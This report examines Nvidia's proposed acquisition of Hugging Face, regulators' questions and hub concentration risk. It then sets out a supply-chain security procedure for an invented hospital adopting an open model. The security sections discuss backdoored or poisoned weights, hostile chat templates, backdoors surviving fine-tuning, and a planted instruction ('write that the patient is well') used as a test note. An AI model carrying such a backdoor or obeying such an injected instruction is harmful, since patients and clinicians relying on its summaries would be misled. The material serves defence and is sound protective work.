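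Nvidia made four promises about the hub. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks whether the company keeps them, found three in Nvidia's filing with the US financial regulator. Huang added the fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia hardware, on his own account and in his announcement on Nvidia's blog.

| Promise | What Nvidia could still change |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face stays an open platform for the whole field | Which models come first in search results and recommendations |
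| People can go on uploading and downloading the models they choose | Prices, speed limits, storage limits and the details of the content policy |
| The hub continues to support other companies' chips | Whose chips get new features first |
| Nvidia hardware will not be required | Which hardware is the default, the cheapest or the easiest to select |

Huang doesn't mention ranking, search or defaults, and doesn't say how long the promises will hold. EconoTimes reports that the hub would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips, which goes further than Huang's own wording.

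Ranking could matter a great deal on a hub where popularity reinforces itself. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. After the purchase, it would control the order of results on a site where it competes with other publishers. It could slightly favour its own models without breaking any of the four promises, and outsiders would find this hard to prove because they don't know how the hub calculates its rankings.

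The promises also depended on people who could leave. Huang resigned on 11 November with immediate effect, and the filing did not include a reason. The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reports that information from the US government had made the board confident that he posed no national security risk. He resumed the job on 1 December, so the man who had promised that Nvidia hardware would not be required was not running the company for almost three weeks. Delangue said that the changes had not derailed the deal.

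### What regulators are asking

The US Justice Department is looking at how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether it could use the hub to hurt its competitors. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not these questions. The department declined to comment. It has been investigating Nvidia for years, including whether the company pressured buyers of its chips, and Nvidia also faces an investigation in France.

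Asking questions about the deal does not amount to objecting to it. As of 4 December it still needed clearance from regulators, and both companies aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. Until the deal is completed, Hugging Face remains a separate company.

Nvidia has promised neutrality before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, whose designs are in the chips of almost every mobile phone, and said it would keep licensing them to everybody. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia would be able to undermine competitors that relied on Arm. Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. Regulators don't have to accept such promises, but they may not respond the same way here, because Arm was harder to replace than a model hub. A company can't swap out a chip design as easily as it can change a download address.

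The closest comparison is with GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018 for $7.5 billion. AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) compares that price with Hugging Face's. Microsoft made familiar promises that GitHub would operate independently and that developers could go on using any language, tool, operating system or cloud. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions, reasoning that closing the platform would make GitHub less valuable to developers, who were able and willing to move elsewhere.

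Microsoft largely kept its word about openness. Developers who work on Linux or sell software for Amazon's cloud still use GitHub freely, and in 2019 GitHub made private repositories free for small teams. But GitHub has become less independent. When its chief executive announced his departure in August 2025, Microsoft moved the service into its AI division and did not appoint a successor. Microsoft's coding assistant, Copilot, also appears prominently throughout the site. Microsoft kept its promises about what people could do on GitHub, but its own product benefited from the site's defaults, which is roughly what critics expect at Hugging Face.

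The comparison has limits. Microsoft wanted to win back developers who distrusted it, and mistreating them would have driven them away. Nvidia has less to fear, because many AI developers depend on its chips whether they like the company or not. On the other hand, model weights are easier to move than a software project, whose issues, discussions and automated tests are tied to GitHub.

### Is one dominant hub a systemic risk?

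A systemic risk is a risk that one failure will disrupt a whole field, not just one company's customers. The argument that Hugging Face poses one is that most users get their models there and substitutes take a long time to arrange, so a single failure would affect all those users at once.

It is nearly true that most users of open-weight models download them from one place. SiliconANGLE calls Hugging Face the "de facto front door" to open AI and says that most enterprises, in practice, get open models through it. But a company that has already downloaded a model and serves it from its own disks doesn't need the hub again until it wants another model. Closed models, which account for most AI usage, don't pass through the hub at all. A failure at Hugging Face would therefore affect developers, researchers and small firms much more than the general public.

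How quickly a user can find a substitute for Hugging Face depends on the model. A user can get a popular Qwen model from ModelScope the same day, but may not find an obscure fine-tune anywhere else, since ModelScope has only about a thirtieth as many repositories as Hugging Face, by Siddiq and colleagues' count. Alibaba runs ModelScope and publishes Qwen, and Google runs Kaggle and publishes Gemma, so a user who moves to either hub to escape Nvidia's influence on Hugging Face comes under the influence of another company with its own models to promote.

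Some substitutes for a hub still depend on it. Cloud catalogues and Kaggle offer thousands of models from Hugging Face, and a mirror may fetch a file from the hub only when somebody asks for it. Suppose two hubs are each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But if the second hub gets its files from the first, any file it hasn't already copied is unavailable whenever the first is down, which is still almost nine hours a year.

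The third premise groups together failures that spread in different ways. An outage affects only people who need a new file while it lasts. A hostile change to a popular model would reach everyone who downloaded the altered version before the change was discovered, which is why the break-in of July 2026 was so alarming even though Hugging Face found no tampering. A fault in the company's software could reach further still, because people also use its Transformers library to load models from other sources, so changing hubs would not protect them.

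The standard reply to worries about depending on one platform is that anyone can copy weights freely, so nobody can cut off access to them. Storage estimates support this. The 2,875 models behind about half of all downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count would take up about 120 terabytes in 16-bit form, assuming each has the 2025 mean of 20.8 billion parameters and so needs about 42 gigabytes. That would fit on six large hard disks. A university could afford the storage even if duplicate formats and old revisions made the total ten times larger.

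A backup copy of a model helps others only if someone makes it before it is needed and is allowed to share it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 became available again quickly because its licence permitted redistribution and thousands of people already had it. A model with no stated licence, or a gated one whose conditions forbid passing it on, might survive on many private disks and still be unavailable to anyone new. Copies of the weights also leave out the discussions, the labels that name base models, the commit history and the links from research papers, which would take far longer to rebuild than the weights would take to copy.

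Copies held elsewhere make the permanent loss of popular models unlikely, so a sudden closure of Hugging Face would probably cause some weeks of confusion rather than a lasting shortage. Copies help less in an hour-long outage, when a service needs the file immediately and nobody has set up a copy for it to use. They don't protect against a biased ranking. Even if someone copied all 3 million models to a new site, most people would still start their search on Hugging Face and take something from the first page.

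## What a downstream user can check and keep

Suppose Elmfield, an invented hospital, wants a language model from a hub to turn long patient notes into half-page summaries for doctors taking over a ward. It plans to run the model on its own servers so that the notes never leave the building. With a few days of work, Elmfield can protect itself well against hostile files, altered models and models that disappear from the hub. The hospital can do much less about backdoors, and it has to measure the model's ordinary mistakes itself.

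### Choosing a publisher

The search brings up an 8-billion-parameter model from Alder and dozens of derivatives, some of them advertised for medical text. Elmfield starts with Alder's own release and reaches it through the link on Alder's website. Following the link guards against impostors, and using the original release means the hospital has to trust one publisher instead of two or three. Somebody could still have stolen Alder's account, and Alder could have trained on poisoned documents without knowing it.

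A medical derivative might well write better summaries. Elmfield can test one alongside the original, but the derivative has to be clearly better to justify relying on another publisher. Alder's licence also forbids medical advice, so the hospital's lawyer asks Alder in writing whether a summary for a doctor counts as advice, and files the reply.

### Downloading one fixed version

Elmfield downloads the files without opening them:

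```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
snapshot_download(
    "alder/alder-8b",
    revision="4f1c9a7e2b8d05c36e91a4b7d2f08c5e7a316b9d",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.jinja", "*.md", "LICENSE*"],
)
```

The long string is the full commit hash, which pins the whole download, including the weights, tokenizer and chat template, to one revision. The last argument lists the file types to fetch, so pickle files and Python code never reach the hospital's disk. A program that loads a model straight from the hub needs the hash in both the line that loads the model and the line that loads the tokenizer.

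Whoever controls a repository can move a branch name or version tag to different files, so neither guarantees that a user will get the same files again. Bandit, the free code checker that Siddiq and colleagues used, therefore flags both `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"` under its rule *B615*.

Pinning a revision protects the user from later changes, but not from problems already in it. Someone who pinned one of Mir2k's language models on 25 November would have avoided the hostile template added the next day, but would still have had the Windows program hidden after the weights.

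Pinning also blocks repairs. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) sorts publishers' changes to their models into 15 types, including bug fixes in a model's code and corrections to its use of memory. Suppose Alder finds that its chat template drops the last line of very long messages, and uploads a corrected one. Elmfield's summaries will keep missing that line until someone at the hospital changes the hash. An unpinned user would get the correction at the next download, along with any new bugs Alder had introduced in the meantime.

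### Opening the files for the first time

Elmfield has already refused the most dangerous kinds of file, but a flaw in the loading software could still let a configuration file run code. The hospital therefore opens the model where there is nothing to steal:

1. Staff recalculate the files' hashes, compare them with the ones recorded for the revision, and copy the files to a machine with no network connection, passwords, access tokens or patient data.
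2. They load the model from an account without administrator rights, using an up-to-date library, with `use_safetensors=True` and `trust_remote_code=False`.
3. They have it summarise some invented notes, because some attacks begin only with the first prediction. Meanwhile they record which files and network addresses the program tries to reach.
4. They wipe the machine.

A virtual machine is a reasonable substitute for a separate computer. A container is easier to set up but shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine, so a flaw there could let hostile code escape.

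This procedure limits the damage from hostile code but may not reveal it, because code that waits a week before acting would behave normally during the test. Elmfield therefore also blocks outgoing connections on the server that will run the model in daily use, since that server only has to receive notes and return summaries. The block also helps against careless software. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports a developer's complaint about packages for a document-processing tool that might "send your documents to some webservice" without warning. For a hospital, that would be a serious breach even if nobody intended harm.

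### Testing on the hospital's own notes

A published benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the model will summarise Elmfield's notes, which are full of local abbreviations and text that doctors have copied from earlier visits. The hospital has the model summarise 300 old notes and asks doctors to mark every missing allergy, wrong dose and invented diagnosis. The sample deliberately includes very long notes, notes that contradict themselves, and notes with a planted instruction such as "write that the patient is well".

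Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in the 300 summaries. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1%. But at 200 summaries a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost two serious errors a day. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors. At five minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours of doctors' time instead of 25. A more practical plan is to start on one ward, show the original note beside each summary, and count the doctors' corrections.

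The test has to use the same set-up as the wards will, including any quantisation. Elmfield should also record the prompt, the software versions and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Developers often leave the temperature at its default. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 692 open-source projects for careless uses of language models. It found at least one call that set no temperature in 304 of them (44%).

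Some faults are unrelated to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues describe a report that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 produced empty tokens endlessly, which crashed the service. A limit on the length and duration of each answer prevents this and takes a minute to add.

None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor, because the doctors don't know the trigger. Running a second model from an unrelated family on the same notes may help a little. If one summary mentions penicillin and the other doesn't, someone should read the note. But this comparison can only reveal a backdoor if one of the notes contains the trigger.

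### What the hospital keeps

If the model passes, Elmfield stores its own copy and has every server load from it. Unit 42 recommends such copies for sensitive or production systems, but only after thorough scanning and checking, since any problems in the original file will also be in the copy. At 16 bits per weight, this model takes up 16 gigabytes, which is small enough to store easily.

The folder should hold more than the weights:

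- the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and model card
- the licence text as it stood on the day of the download, and Alder's reply about summaries
- the repository's address, the commit hash and a hash of each file
- the test notes, the results and the name of whoever approved the model
- the versions of the software that loaded it, or a saved image of the whole set-up

The copy protects against an outage, a deleted repository or a stranger who takes over Alder's old name. But an intruder in the hospital's network could alter the copy, so Elmfield makes the folder read-only and keeps the list of hashes on a different system.

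### Reviewing updates and retiring the model

The weights and the software that loads them need different treatment. Elmfield installs security fixes for Transformers within days, because the library handles files from strangers and attackers learn about its flaws from public announcements. It then reruns a short test, since a new library version can change the summaries slightly. The weights can wait, because old numbers don't become easier to break into. A workable rule for new weights is to treat each revision as a new model and adopt it only if:

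1. it corrects a problem that affects the hospital, or does clearly better on the hospital's own test;
2. somebody has read the publisher's explanation and compared all the text files, including the chat template, with the old ones;
3. it passes the same isolated loading and the same tests as the first version, including every case that went wrong in the past;
4. the old version remains ready for use.

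Waiting two weeks before adopting a new revision does little harm unless it contains an urgent fix. Researchers exposed Mir2k's altered templates on the day they appeared, and the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 was gone in about five days. But waiting works only if other people are checking for problems. The Qwen2 mining campaign began in September and was still running at the end of October.

This rule shouldn't create much work. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects and found that developers had added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 releases, about one in seven. They changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. These figures come from the projects' own code, so they would not include a publisher's changes to an unpinned model.

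The same research found that projects tend to add models without removing the old ones, so retiring a model needs some attention. When Elmfield replaces Alder's model, it removes the old model's address from its programs, default settings, code comments and documentation, so that a forgotten script or a new employee doesn't pick it up years later. The hospital keeps one archived copy for as long as it may have to explain an old summary, and records in each summary which revision produced it. If it has fine-tuned the model on real notes, it has to protect the weights like patient records, because the weights may contain memorised text.

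### Which control covers which risk

In this table, "full" means the control removes the risk if the hospital carries it out correctly, for instance if it has found Alder's real website.

| Control | Hostile code | Backdoor or errors in the weights | Impostor | Later change at the same address | Model disappears | Licence trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original publisher, found through its own website | Partial | Partial | Full | None | None | Partial |
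| Full commit hash | None | None | None | Full | None | None |
| Weights-only format, no repository code | Partial | None | None | None | None | None |
| Isolated first load | Partial | None | None | None | None | None |
| No outgoing connections in daily use | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Prompt security fixes for the loading library | Partial | None | None | None | None | None |
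| Tests on the hospital's own notes | None | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Private copy with licence and records | None | None | None | Full | Full | Partial |

The table lists more controls against hostile code than against any other risk. None is complete, but an attacker would have to get past several at once. No control is rated "full" against backdoors and errors, and adding more of these controls wouldn't provide full protection. For example, blocking outgoing connections stops a backdoored model from sending notes to an attacker, but not from leaving an allergy out of a summary.

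### What official guidance asks for

In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its guidance on AI supply chains together with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the UK. The full text is in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ).

Much of Elmfield's procedure follows this guidance. The agencies advise organisations to use models from reputable publishers, prefer weights-only formats, check hashes or signatures, and keep a register of approved versions. They also advise organisations to verify and test each new version before using it, and to protect their test data, because a comparison with tampered data is worthless. Their advice to quarantine files on isolated systems covers only outside datasets, but they say to treat everything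 from the web as untrusted, so it makes sense to isolate models too.

NCSC-NZ also lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malware or poisoning hidden in a model. This is the least convincing part of the guidance, because some backdoors survive fine-tuning, and compression by quantisation can even activate harmful behaviour. All three techniques also change the weights, so they no longer match the publisher's hashes. The agencies leave each organisation to set its own priorities, so a small clinic gets a long list of measures without being told which to do first.

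The agencies describe attacks on data and models and link them to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, which helps people use the same names for the same attacks. NIST's 2024 profile for developing generative AI securely is more practical. It recommends verifying the integrity and origin of any acquired model, and scanning and testing it before use.

OWASP (2026), the security organisation behind the CycloneDX format, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. Supply-chain risks are now fourth, behind prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and giving models too much power to act, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. They were third in the 2025 edition, whose entry, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, mentions adapters shared on Hugging Face. The ranking reflects experts'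 priorities, so the lower place is not evidence that downloaded models have become safer.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell software or connected devices, but not a hospital that builds a tool for its own wards. If Dunlin sold a similar program in the EU, it would have to take due care that third-party components, including free ones, did not make the program insecure. A model inside the program would presumably count as a component. Medical devices fall under separate rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 has required companies since 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

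### What developers actually do

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found at least one call without a fixed model version in 381 of their 692 projects (55%). The figure includes calls to commercial services, where the developer gives a model's general name and the provider chooses the version. The program they used to detect these calls checks one file at a time, so it can wrongly flag a project that sets the version in another file. A manual check found that 13 of its 97 version warnings were wrong and that it had missed 14 real cases, so the errors roughly cancel out.

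Specifying a version is probably even less common for hub models alone. Of 401 popular open-source applications that used them in early 2024, only 47 (12%) specified a model version anywhere, and some of those used tags that the publisher could move to a different version.

Few developers seem to verify their downloads. The work on flagged models did not find hash or signature checks among the recurring patterns in code that refers to such models. There is no comparable count for isolation. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers discussed sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted part of the machine, but these were complicated to set up, so few developers adopted them.

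The broadest study of what developers themselves report used a trained classifier to find 312,868 posts discussing security on Hugging Face and in linked GitHub projects. The researchers read a sample of 753 posts and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE number, so official lists of flaws cover a tiny part of what developers talk about.

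| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions | Problems per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 | 2.6 |
| Outside packages, tools and services | 339 | 289 | 1.2 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 5.0 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 12.8 |

Developers evidently know how to replace a faulty package, but have few remedies for a faulty model. Most of the model solutions were filters or changes to the prompt, which don't change the weights. The ratios are rough, because a software fix sometimes solves a model problem. The total is also higher than the number of attacks, because about 13% of the posts the researchers checked had nothing to do with security, and the most common problem by far was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. The researchers count this as a security issue because it can make a system unavailable.

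Unsafe opening of files such as pickles came up 85 times. Copying settings without understanding them also caused problems. In one case, users exposed more than 1,000 installations of the image-generation program ComfyUI by starting it with an option that opened it to the internet.

### A lone researcher and a large firm

In about ten minutes, a researcher working alone can find the official repository, copy the full hash into her code, restrict the file types and refuse to run code from the repository. Others will also need the hash to repeat her experiment. She can first load the model on a machine rented for an hour, with none of her passwords or access tokens on it. Keeping a copy of the model on an external disk costs almost nothing. She can skip the approval register and most of the monitoring, because a mistake would probably spoil an experiment rather than harm a patient.

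A large firm can carry out all of Elmfield's steps, but has to repeat them for many models. If it uses 400 models and spends 25 hours testing each, the testing takes 10,000 hours, or a year's work for about six people. It therefore has to reserve the full test for models that could do serious harm.

The firm gains more from automation. One internal mirror can serve every team, and the network can block direct downloads from the hub. A code checker such as Bandit can reject code that downloads a model without fixing its version, before that code reaches a product. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending all model calls through one shared module that accepts only fixed versions. This is realistic even for existing software, because the median affected project had only four files with the problems they looked for.

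### Duties that hubs and libraries could take over

Much of this work is the same for every hospital and researcher, so it makes little sense for each to do it separately. A library could record the exact commit hash of each download in a file beside the program, and reuse that hash unless the user asked for an update. Package managers for ordinary software have done this for years with "lock files". *When AI Models Become Dependencies* likewise suggests that hubs standardise how publishers number versions and how users validate them.

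A serious objection to pinning by default is that people who freeze a version tend to leave it frozen. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 came out with important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. A lock file would need a companion service that told users when a publisher had corrected or withdrawn a revision they had pinned, and why. Publishers would have to distinguish urgent corrections from routine changes, which few do now.

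Library makers can also require users to ask explicitly for old, insecure formats before they will work, as Digregorio and colleagues recommend. The developers of Skops did this after the researchers' report by adding an `allow_pickle` option. A developer on GitHub proposed a similar change to Transformers that would make pickle available only to users who had changed a setting on their machine.

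Hubs could also label files more honestly. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Hugging Face labeled both "Safe" overall, although none of the scanners supported the format. A "Not checked" label would have been accurate and required no extra scanning.

Isolation is the hardest duty to shift away from the user, because the code has to run somewhere and many models need direct access to a GPU. A library could still load each new model in a separate process without access to the network or the user's passwords, and ask the user before granting either. That would break some models that fetch extra files as they start. Their publishers could fix this by putting the files in the repository, where a commit hash would cover them.
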